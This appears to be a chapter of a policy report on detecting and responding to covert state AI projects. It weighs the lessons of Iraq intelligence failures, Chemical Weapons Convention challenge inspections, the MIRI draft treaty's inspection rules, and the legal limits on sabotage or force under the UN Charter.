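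On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq after three months of work. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had found no mobile laboratories. He was overseeing the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but Iraq still could not account for all its old chemical and biological stocks, and he expected the remaining work to take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

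The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles. The final report Charles Duelfer delivered in 2004 concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991, and abandoned large-scale biological work by 1996. Two captured trailers that looked like Curveball's laboratories almost certainly made hydrogen. The agencies had been right about the missiles, and Duelfer's team thought that Saddam hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended.

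The inquiries mostly blame poor method for the intelligence failure over Iraq. The WMD Commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their views, but its own interviews suggest that pressure may not have needed to be explicit. The Department of Energy rejected the centrifuge theory but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and one of its analysts admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" otherwise.

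### Counting one witness twice

Almost 100 reports from one man, Curveball, looked like a large body of evidence, and daily briefings added to that impression by repeating claims from the same source as if they were new confirmation. The error also spread to judgements about chemical weapons, which Curveball had never described. Some chemical weapons analysts doubted that Iraq had large stocks until his reports of mobile germ laboratories persuaded them that it was hiding things.

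Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state has a covert AI project. Analysts then receive a report of a sign, such as a guarded building with a large power supply, that appears in 80% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones. Because the sign is eight times as common in real cases, it multiplies the odds of a project by eight, from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%. A second, independent report of equally strong evidence raises the odds to 64:19, or about 77%. If both reports come from the same source, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at about 30%.

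The starting figure also matters, as the table shows. The last column gives the probability when analysts look for the sign and do not find it.

| Starting chance | One sign | Two independent signs | Two reports, one source | Sign sought but absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 67% | 5% |

Two honest agencies can read the same evidence and disagree because they started from different assumptions. In 2002, Iraq's record justified a high initial estimate of the probability that it had banned weapons, but it was a mistake to stop revising that estimate.

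The example also shows what was wrong with the argument about the tubes. All the American agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this agreement to policymakers. But a sign is informative only if it is more common in guilty states than in innocent ones, and an innocent Iraq that was making rockets would have wanted the same tubes. The same problem arises with a large order of AI chips, which a cloud company would also place.

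### Treating silence as concealment

The CIA told a senior policymaker in a memorandum that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM" indicated that the mobile laboratories were well hidden. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers used, analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. They also dismissed Iraq's explanation of the tubes as a cover story. In 12 years, no American agency produced a paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. British officials never examined the possibility either, according to the Chilcot findings in Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government*.

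A search that finds nothing is less informative when a state is good at concealment, but it still lowers the estimated probability of guilt. Suppose that good concealment cuts the chance of seeing the sign in a real case from 80% to 20%. A failed search then lowers the 5% estimate to about 4.5%, instead of 1.2%. An absence is evidence against a state only when it is more likely if the state is guilty than if it is innocent, as with the lack of published fission research that Flyorov noticed in 1942. The analysts of 2002 had no such reason to find an empty site suspicious.

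### Why an innocent state may act guilty

Saddam made the error more likely. According to Duelfer's team, he needed to appear disarmed so that the UN would lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to believe that he still had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even where it had nothing to hide, because a thorough inspection would have exposed its weakness. Even his senior commanders were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and some went on believing in a hidden reserve.

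*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models a weaker state that can refuse inspections and leave a stronger one unsure whether it is armed. This doubt deters attack to some extent, so it serves as a cheap substitute for real weapons. Ambiguity can therefore reduce the spread of weapons, but the stronger state, still unsure, may attack a state that has no weapons.

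A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that 90% of states with a covert AI project would refuse, and that half of innocent states would also refuse, to protect commercial or military secrets. A refusal would then raise the probability that a state has a covert project from 30% to about 44%. The share of innocent states that refuse could well be higher in AI, where companies guard their training methods and a government might want its rivals to think it has a secret model.

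In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine the problem from the stronger state's side. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make, rather than from economic growth, which other theorists had used to explain preventive war. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of war deters it and peace holds. But a state that can hide it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this and may attack first, without conclusive evidence.

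In a simplified calculation, an attack seems worthwhile to a rival once the probability that a hidden project exists exceeds C/L, where L is the loss the rival would suffer if the project succeeded and C is the loss it would suffer in a war that was sure to stop it. If L is ten times C, the threshold is 10%, and nine out of ten attacks launched at that level of suspicion would hit a state with no project. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more often it will strike states that are not arming.

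Debs and Monteiro use the theory to explain the invasion of Iraq. The theory explains why the US government would accept a risk of error better than it explains why US analysts became so certain. David Lake, a political scientist who replied to them, had earlier put more weight on self-deception in both governments. The evidence about the aluminum tubes and the informant Curveball supports Lake on this point, because better analysis of information the agencies already had would have reduced their confidence before the war.

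### The Beijing complex

A suspicion about a building site near Beijing shows how the same mistakes could be made in an AI case. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a commentary online by March 2026, the Atlantic Council fellow Joe Webster suggests that a vast new military complex could conceal a data centre for training AGI. Webster first published the idea in his own newsletter, the China-Russia Report, and labels it as personal opinion.

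The facts about the site come from a Financial Times story of 30 January 2025, which drew on satellite images and American officials, according to SAN's *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. The Planet Labs images show a construction site of about 6 square kilometres (1,500 acres), 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing, according to Construction Briefing's *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex* (2025). Main construction began in mid-2024. The EurAsian Times mentions deep excavations and at least 100 cranes. Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* adds that guards restrict access and signs warn against drones, although there was no visible military presence. American intelligence officials believe that China is building a wartime command centre with bunkers, which is a plausible inference.

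Many outlets repeated the story, but their reports do not corroborate it because they all relied on the same newspaper. Xataka On's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Scale of China’s Military Ambitions* even introduced an error by giving the area as 3,700 acres. That is the equivalent of 1,500 hectares, so someone probably confused the units.

Webster makes a further inference from the site's size, secrecy and underground works, and from a nearby lake that could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would hide such evidence if it had a covert programme. That is true, but analysts used the same argument about Iraq's mobile laboratories, and it would apply to any other guarded site in China.

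The physical argument is also weak. Webster compares the complex with a data centre of about 92 acres that Meta is building in Louisiana. That figure appears to be the floor area of Meta's buildings, about 4 million square feet. The Louisiana site itself covers some 2,250 acres and is larger than the Beijing complex. A lake is also a poor place to hide heat, since the seabed study by Teague and colleagues found that calm lakes warm more than open coasts. A command centre would have guards, bunkers and deep excavations with or without a data centre, so these signs barely change the probability that it has one.

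Other evidence could change the strength of the suspicion. Webster has in mind a cluster of hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips. A million H100s would need about 1,300 MW, so analysts could look for power lines, substations and cooling equipment far beyond the needs of a headquarters. That many chips would also make up more than a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has, and a gap of that size should be noticeable in chip records. If neither sign appeared, the suspicion should weaken.

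China's stated ambitions leave the question open. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top priority for the Communist Party and points to a Beijing institute devoted to it, which the city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. This priority makes China more likely to fund a very large AGI project, but it also gives China less reason to hide one, because it can do much of the work openly and no treaty forbids it. On the public evidence, the claim justifies a closer look at the site's power supply and perhaps a private question, but not a penalty.

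### Who should judge

National intelligence agencies usually notice a hidden project first, and they have secret information that no international body can match. Their judgments are less reliable when their own government wants a particular answer, and agreement between agencies may mean little if they all rely on the same source. Several services met in 2001 and judged Curveball's main claims reliable, but he was the only source they were assessing. In late 2002 an official of the service that handled him told the CIA privately that he might be a fabricator and that the service would deny this in public. The agencies' knowledge of AI may also be limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has warned that the United States and its allies cannot yet follow Chinese AI research in the detail that policy requires.

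A joint technical body would let the accuser and the accused examine the evidence together. Wasil and colleagues report that the commission set up under the first START treaty, along with ordinary diplomacy, settled compliance disputes between Washington and Moscow. This worked because both governments wanted the treaty to survive. The commission's successor under New START could not resolve the 2023 charge against Russia. A body run by the United States and China would help clear up honest misunderstandings about a data centre, but either country could block a finding against itself.

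Independent assessment has the best record in the Iraq case. The IAEA was right about both the tubes and the forged documents, helped by its access to Iraqi sites and its knowledge of Iraq's earlier declarations. But its failure before 1991 shows that independence is of little use if inspectors see only what a state chooses to declare. An independent panel on AI would have no right of access today, and it would have to compete with the leading AI companies for technical staff.

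The most workable arrangement is probably for national agencies to bring a case and an independent panel to assess it. The panel could follow the method of the Butler Review, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), which checked official assessments against a list of all the underlying intelligence, including reports that analysts had rejected. Agencies would not give foreign experts the names of their informants, but they could give each original source a number, so that the panel could tell whether ten reports came from ten people or from one. A dishonest agency could still falsify the numbers, which is one reason to require physical evidence as well before any severe response.

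The Butler Review also distinguishes a capability from a programme. A state has a capability when it has the knowledge, facilities and materials to make a weapon, and a programme when it has assigned people and money to the task. In AI, a cluster of 100,000 chips is a capability. To show a covert weapons project, the panel would also need evidence of what the staff are training and for whom.

### How much proof each response should need

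International law sets no single standard of proof, though the International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. A similar scale would suit covert AI projects, with stronger evidence required for responses that do more harm or are harder to reverse. The thresholds below are a proposal that no government has adopted, and they use percentages so that officials have to state how sure they are.

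| Response | Chance that the project exists | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | 5 to 10% | A specific fact that the state could explain |
| Request for an inspection | About 30% | A sign that fits a covert project better than ordinary business |
| Temporary hold on chip deliveries | Above 50% | Two signs from separate sources |
| Broad sanctions | About 80% | Review by an independent panel, after the state has had a chance to reply |
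| Sabotage or a strike | Above 95% | Physical evidence, and proof of what the project is building and how soon it would be dangerous |

The Security Council placed the burden of proof on Iraq, which had a legal duty to account for its weapons. A state suspected of a covert AI project has no such duty today, so the burden has to fall on its accusers.

Someone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction may find the last threshold far too high. If L is the loss of everyone alive, C/L is tiny, and even a small suspicion seems to justify an attack. But C may be enormous too, because a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could kill millions of people. Low thresholds would also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects an attack whether or not it has a project gains little by not having one. The more serious difficulty is that a training run can end within months, before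 investigators reach 95% confidence. A high threshold for force is therefore tolerable only if questions and inspections follow the first signs within days or weeks.

The percentages also depend on error rates that nobody has yet measured for AI. In the earlier example, three independent signs would raise the chance of a project to about 96%, just enough for the last row of the table. If each sign appeared in 20% of innocent cases instead of 10%, the chance would be only 77%. Agencies could start measuring the false-alarm rate now by testing their methods on commercial data centres whose purpose they already know.

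## Demanding an explanation and inspecting the site

A government that reasonably suspects another state can ask it to explain its activities and, if the explanation is inadequate, ask to inspect the site. For AI, only asking for an explanation is possible today, and no rule obliges the other state to answer.

Even a private question, if it is specific enough to answer, shows the suspected state what foreign agencies have noticed and perhaps how they noticed it. It also gives a guilty state time to move equipment or finish the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets strict deadlines meant to limit that time.

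### The chemical weapons procedure

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* encourages members to raise doubts about compliance privately first. A state questioned about its compliance must reply within 10 days with enough information to settle the doubt, and must explain how the information settles it.

The worried state can also formally request clarification through the convention's Executive Council. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the accused state again has 10 days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the worried state can ask for further clarification, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the evidence. After 60 days without a resolution, the worried state can request a special session of all the members.

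A state may demand a challenge inspection without first asking for an explanation. It can choose any place under another member's control, declared or not, but must say which rule it thinks that member has broken and give its evidence. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors and must warn the accused state at least 12 hours before they land.

The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Since the Council has 41 members, stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both countries have seats, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them don't vote to stop it.

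Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused state must bring inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. It may dispute where the boundary runs, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. They then have 84 hours to inspect unless the state agrees to more. The visit can last 192 hours, or eight days, as a timeline in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) shows.

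While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits and can check departing vehicles, though not people or private cars. They send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

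The inspectors cannot force their way in. A state that turns them away breaks its duty to admit them, and the Council can take the matter to the full membership and the UN Security Council.

### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had made a request since the convention took effect in 1997. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, still described the mechanism as unused.

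Tucker (2002) recounts in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Russia used a chemical weapon against a former double agent in Britain in 2018, but even then, FDD notes, the convention's members did not call for an investigation inside Russia.

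Tucker expected three concerns to deter governments from demanding an inspection: the politics of doing so, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the chance that the accused would demand one in return. FDD adds the fear of a refusal, which would show publicly how little the OPCW can do. If an inspection did go ahead, Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. They might also find nothing because the state had cleaned the site in time, and their report could then make later sanctions harder to justify.

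Members have preferred gentler methods. In March 2026 France sent the Council a joint request for formal clarification, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote to the Council again about the request 60 days later, so the matter does not seem to have been resolved by the 10-day deadline. The OPCW has also sent special missions to several countries, including Britain and Ukraine. Ukraine, which believed it was under chemical attack, invited the inspectors to its own territory. Such invitations would be of little use against a covert AI project, because there may be no victim to invite inspectors until the state uses its system.

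*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. Syria had let in earlier inspectors while continuing to hide and use chemical weapons, so another inspection might not have stopped it. But if Syria had refused, the allies could at least have taken a clear breach to other governments.

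The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations without leaving any record of it. But officials warned in 2002 that the right to demand one would lose credibility unless someone used it soon. Preparations for using it are also incomplete. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies that inspectors could use. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

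### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded access to suspected nuclear sites in North Korea and failed to get it. In 1992 North Korea gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material, but the agency's analysis suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked for more information and for access to two undeclared sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, where samples could show how much plutonium the country had produced.

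The agency had a strong reason to persist, because it had missed Iraq's hidden programme before 1991. Time's *Bomb Brigades* describes it as hoping to avoid a similar embarrassment. But by the IAEA's own account, it first proposed an informal visit by officials, because it thought North Korea would accept this more readily than a special inspection, a formal measure that the agency had never used at an undeclared site. On 9 January 1993 it indicated that it might invoke its formal powers. A mission it sent to Pyongyang later that month did not secure access.

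The Director General, Hans Blix, made the formal demand on 9 February. The agency's Board of Governors backed him on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Six days later the Board repeated its call for access, which it considered "essential and urgent", according to a United Nations record. On 1 April, 51 days after the demand, it found North Korea in non-compliance and took the case to the Security Council. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) contains both that finding and the agency's admission that it could not verify whether North Korea had diverted nuclear material.

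The finding did not get inspectors into the sites, and by November North Korea was also keeping them out of places they had visited routinely, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The IAEA said in *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) that it had been unable to carry out its agreement with the country fully since 1993. By then North Korea had also disabled the agency's seals and cameras. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and the UN responded with its first sanctions on the country's nuclear programme.

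North Korea refused to admit the inspectors, although they had recognised from small samples that its declaration was false and it had no legal right to keep them out. Its government evidently judged that a non-compliance finding would do it less harm than letting them in. A state that valued a covert AI project as highly as North Korea valued its nuclear programme could make the same choice, so an inspection procedure needs a credible penalty for refusal.

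### Faster deadlines and a veto in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues modelled the MIRI draft's inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They shortened the time allowed for an explanation from 10 days to 5 because digital technology moves quickly, and they say even 5 days may be too long.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a formal question | 10 days | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
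| Decision to inspect | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Needs consensus on the Council |
| Access | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| Limit on numbers | None | 20 a year in each country |
| Inspectors | No nationals of the accuser or the accused | Only people whom both states approve |
| People leaving the site | Inspectors may not search them | Officials may search them |

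Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, but the MIRI draft changes this to require the agreement of every member of the Executive Council. The draft does not require an accused state to stand aside, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. It also sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so an accused member could delay an inspection without voting no.

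Under the draft, the two powers would still have other sources of information, since each would run its own verification effort and receive everything that the agreement's technical staff collected. But a state that could not get its rival's consent to inspect a data centre might take the more harmful step of disabling it, which would not require consent. The draft would let a state take protective action, such as sabotage, as a last resort if it had credible evidence, and the Council would review the action only afterwards.

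The parties could remove the veto by adopting the convention's rule that the accused does not vote. On a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone, so each power would have a right to inspect the other on demand. The limit of 20 inspections a year would protect both from harassment. Either government seems unlikely to sign such a text, and they may be willing to consider an agreement only if it keeps the consensus rule.

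### Whether inspectors would arrive in time

A large cluster could break the draft's limit on training before its owner had to answer the first question. In practice, an H100 delivers perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its peak at the usual 16-bit precision. The earlier calculations assumed 10^15. At the lower rate, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The time they need to reach the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is:

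10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

If a rival asked about the site on the day the run began, the run would pass the ceiling two days before the explanation was due. The same cluster would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
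| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Under the low ceiling, inspectors would usually arrive too late to prevent the first breach, but other states would still have some time to act before the breach became dangerous. A run of 10^24 FLOP is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. If the Council took three weeks to approve an inspection, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have reached about 10^25 FLOP by the time the inspectors entered. A run of that size would be a serious violation, but it would still be far smaller than the largest runs.

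With a ceiling of 10^27, inspectors would have months to reach a site before a training run there exceeded the limit. They would also have less room for error, because they would be trying to stop a run that the parties had agreed was too dangerous. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, so a state that had to stop after 80% of a run would keep a model nearly as capable as the finished one.

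What inspectors can prove depends on what the agreement forbids. A finished training run leaves no residue like the plutonium waste in North Korea, and the owner can delete the records. But to enforce the MIRI draft's 16-chip cap at an undeclared site, inspectors would only have to count the chips, not prove what they had computed. A cluster of 10,000 chips fills about 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a state could hardly remove in 24 hours while foreign officials watched the gates.

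Model weights are much harder to secure than hardware. Someone could send them over a network before the inspectors arrive or carry them out on a drive, which is a good reason to let officials search people as they leave. Inspectors can take control of the hardware and so prevent the next training run, but other states still cannot be sure that no copies of the last model remain.

### Access reassures rivals and exposes secrets

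A state that is not secretly developing an AI weapon still has other secrets to protect from inspectors. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to this problem. A state needs enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Even when both governments would prefer to limit their weapons, they can reach an agreement only if each can safely allow the least access that would satisfy the other.

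Inspectors who examine a data centre's power supply and cooling system to estimate the size of a training run also learn how to disable the site. They could learn exactly what the chips had been doing from the software and logs, but these could also expose the training methods that give a company its lead.

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how much access to allow inspectors. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would need an on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. Other differences remained, and the treaty the two countries signed later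 that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

The MIRI figure of 20 a year is also a political judgement. Suppose a country has 50 equally suspicious buildings, one of which hides a project that inspectors would recognise on entering. They would have a 6% chance of finding it with three inspections, 14% with seven and 40% with 20. If the state had spread the project over five of the buildings, the chance of finding at least one part would be 28%, 55% and 93%. Good intelligence would improve these odds, so a fixed number of inspections offers much more assurance when satellites and chip records have shortened the list of suspect buildings.

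Daley argues that AI makes the old dilemma worse because its parts reinforce one another. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. Restricting access leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand even more access. Better AI tools help inspectors detect cheating from little data, but they also help them infer things the inspected state never meant to disclose. A power record that seems harmless when the parties sign might reveal details of a training method when analyzed with a model released two years later.

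This is a persuasive account of why technical progress may not make inspection easier to accept, but it doesn't show that the problem must keep growing. Better tools could also let inspectors manage with less data. Which effect is stronger will depend on what inspectors collect and who keeps it. Daley discusses a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. He thinks even this requires both sides to value the warning, and that a country that expects a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join.

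### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access, in which inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host can remove papers, cover equipment or let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item has nothing to do with chemical weapons. British officials tested these rules in trial inspections of their own government sites and concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, according to a presentation that Tucker summarises. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

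These rules would need to change to work for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover its computers and log them off, which protects unrelated secrets in a chemical plant but would hide the main evidence in a data centre. AI inspectors would need to see the machines while the host kept the code and weights private. They could count the chips, measure electricity use and check the speed of the network cables. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could limit a cluster to permitted work.

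Inspectors could learn what a declared cluster has computed by rerunning part of the work and comparing the results. That would give stronger assurance but also expose more of the owner's methods to them. For military and intelligence data centres, Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. They acknowledge that current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that an owner could exploit. Until better equipment exists, they would keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off.

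The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a more limited model. American and Soviet inspectors continuously watched the gates of former missile factories and could weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left, but they did not enter the buildings. Similar monitoring at a data centre could record its power use and network traffic. It would work best at declared sites, where both sides had agreed on the equipment in advance.

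Managed access also makes a refusal more informative. In the earlier example, a refusal raised the estimated chance of a covert project only from 30% to 44%, because half of innocent states would also refuse to protect their secrets. If a trusted procedure protected those secrets well enough that only 10% of innocent states refused, a refusal would raise the chance to 79%. Neither refusal rate for innocent states is measured, but the comparison suggests that protecting the accused state's secrets also helps the accuser.

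### Whether China would cheat while others complied

Some critics think any such agreement would favour the less scrupulous side. Dodge and Hochberg make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not. They expect China to support AI arms control for this reason, and because a slowdown would help it catch up. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

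Dodge and Hochberg also think that verification is impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and to develop AI as quickly as possible themselves.

Verification researchers accept part of this. Scher and colleagues say that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether someone is using an existing one for a forbidden task, and they are unsure how well anyone could monitor use. They also concede that a few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers might escape notice. They answer that the largest projects still depend on a narrow chip supply chain, and that each power could use its own intelligence agencies to check the other's declarations.

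The critics' plan to deny chips to China requires governments to know where chips go, and inspectors would need much the same knowledge to find a hidden cluster. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how badly the present controls leak, citing a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Unless governments can close these gaps, both denial and verification will suffer. Closing them would make verification more practical, although denial would still have the advantage of not needing China's cooperation.

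The claim that open societies expose more of themselves is harder to answer. An American engineer who discovered a secret project could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by speaking out. Scher and colleagues would require every party to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and would treat retaliation as a violation of the agreement. These protections would reduce the imbalance but not remove it, because asylum helps only people who can leave the country.

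American law can limit inspectors' access to American sites. A company can refuse consent to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the government then needs a warrant. The 1998 law that implements the convention also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether Washington would keep the same exception for American AI laboratories.

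The two camps also disagree about how much harm cheating would do. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to stay ahead, so they count any limit that binds only Americans as a loss. Scher and colleagues think the race itself could end in human extinction, so they could accept an agreement that slowed both countries even if China partly evaded it. Better inspections would give both camps less cheating to fear, but would not settle whether winning the race is safe.

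## Who may lawfully order or take action

A government needs a legal basis for responding to strong evidence of a covert AI project or to a state's flat refusal to admit inspectors. It can protest or stop buying that state's goods without much legal difficulty. Sabotage and force are harder to justify legally, and the first place to look for permission is the UN Charter.

### The ban on force and the Security Council's powers

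Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) sets out three exceptions: a state may use force on another's territory with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence.

The ban on the use of force covers every kind of weapon, as the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, confirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear arms. An article on the legal website Just Security reasons from this that existing law applies to AI whenever it fits what a state is doing, even though AI is not itself a weapon. Bombing a data centre is therefore a use of force. A cyberattack that wrecks the centre's cooling plant probably is too. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, records agreement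 among its experts that physically destructive operations count as force, but no agreement on how far the term extends to operations that damage nothing physical. It is therefore uncertain whether an attack that only corrupts a model's weights would count.

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures such as an embargo or, if it thinks these inadequate, authorise force. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and all UN members must carry it out even where another treaty says otherwise.

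The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has used the term broadly. In 1992 its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was itself a threat. In 2014 the Council applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which no government had caused. The Council can also find a threat when no treaty has been broken. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but the Council still found a threat and imposed sanctions. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1995 that deciding what counts as a threat is largely a political judgement, but that the Council must respect the Charter's purposes and principles.

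The UN Security Council could call a covert AI project a threat to the peace without waiting for an AI treaty. It could also make general rules, as it did in 2004 when Resolution 1540 required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to declare its large computing clusters. Some governments complained at the time that 15 states were legislating for all the others, and they would have more reason to complain about a rule that reached so much civilian industry.

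So far the Council has treated AI as a subject for discussion. It scheduled a meeting on AI's risks for 23 September 2026, with briefings from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Bengio is vice-chair of a new UN scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), to assess evidence and build agreement between countries. The panel could one day advise the Council on a suspected project, but it has no power to enter a data centre.

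### How a veto would stop the Council

Each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a Chapter VII decision by voting against it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that American and Chinese companies are far ahead of all others in frontier AI, so the two states best able to run a large covert project can each veto the response to it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, and permanent members have largely ignored the requirement. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine.

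A permanent member of the Security Council can also use its veto to protect an ally. In May 2022, 13 members voted for tighter sanctions on North Korea after a series of missile tests, but China and Russia vetoed them. Two years later, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions. A small country that hosted a hidden computing cluster for a permanent member could expect similar protection. The Council can therefore act only against states with no protector among the five permanent members, and few of those states could obtain enough chips to pose a serious threat.

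If a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the case and recommend collective measures under a procedure that dates from 1950. In March 2022, 141 states voted there to deplore the invasion of Ukraine. Such a vote can help governments politically justify their own sanctions, but it is not binding, and most lawyers doubt that it could make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful.

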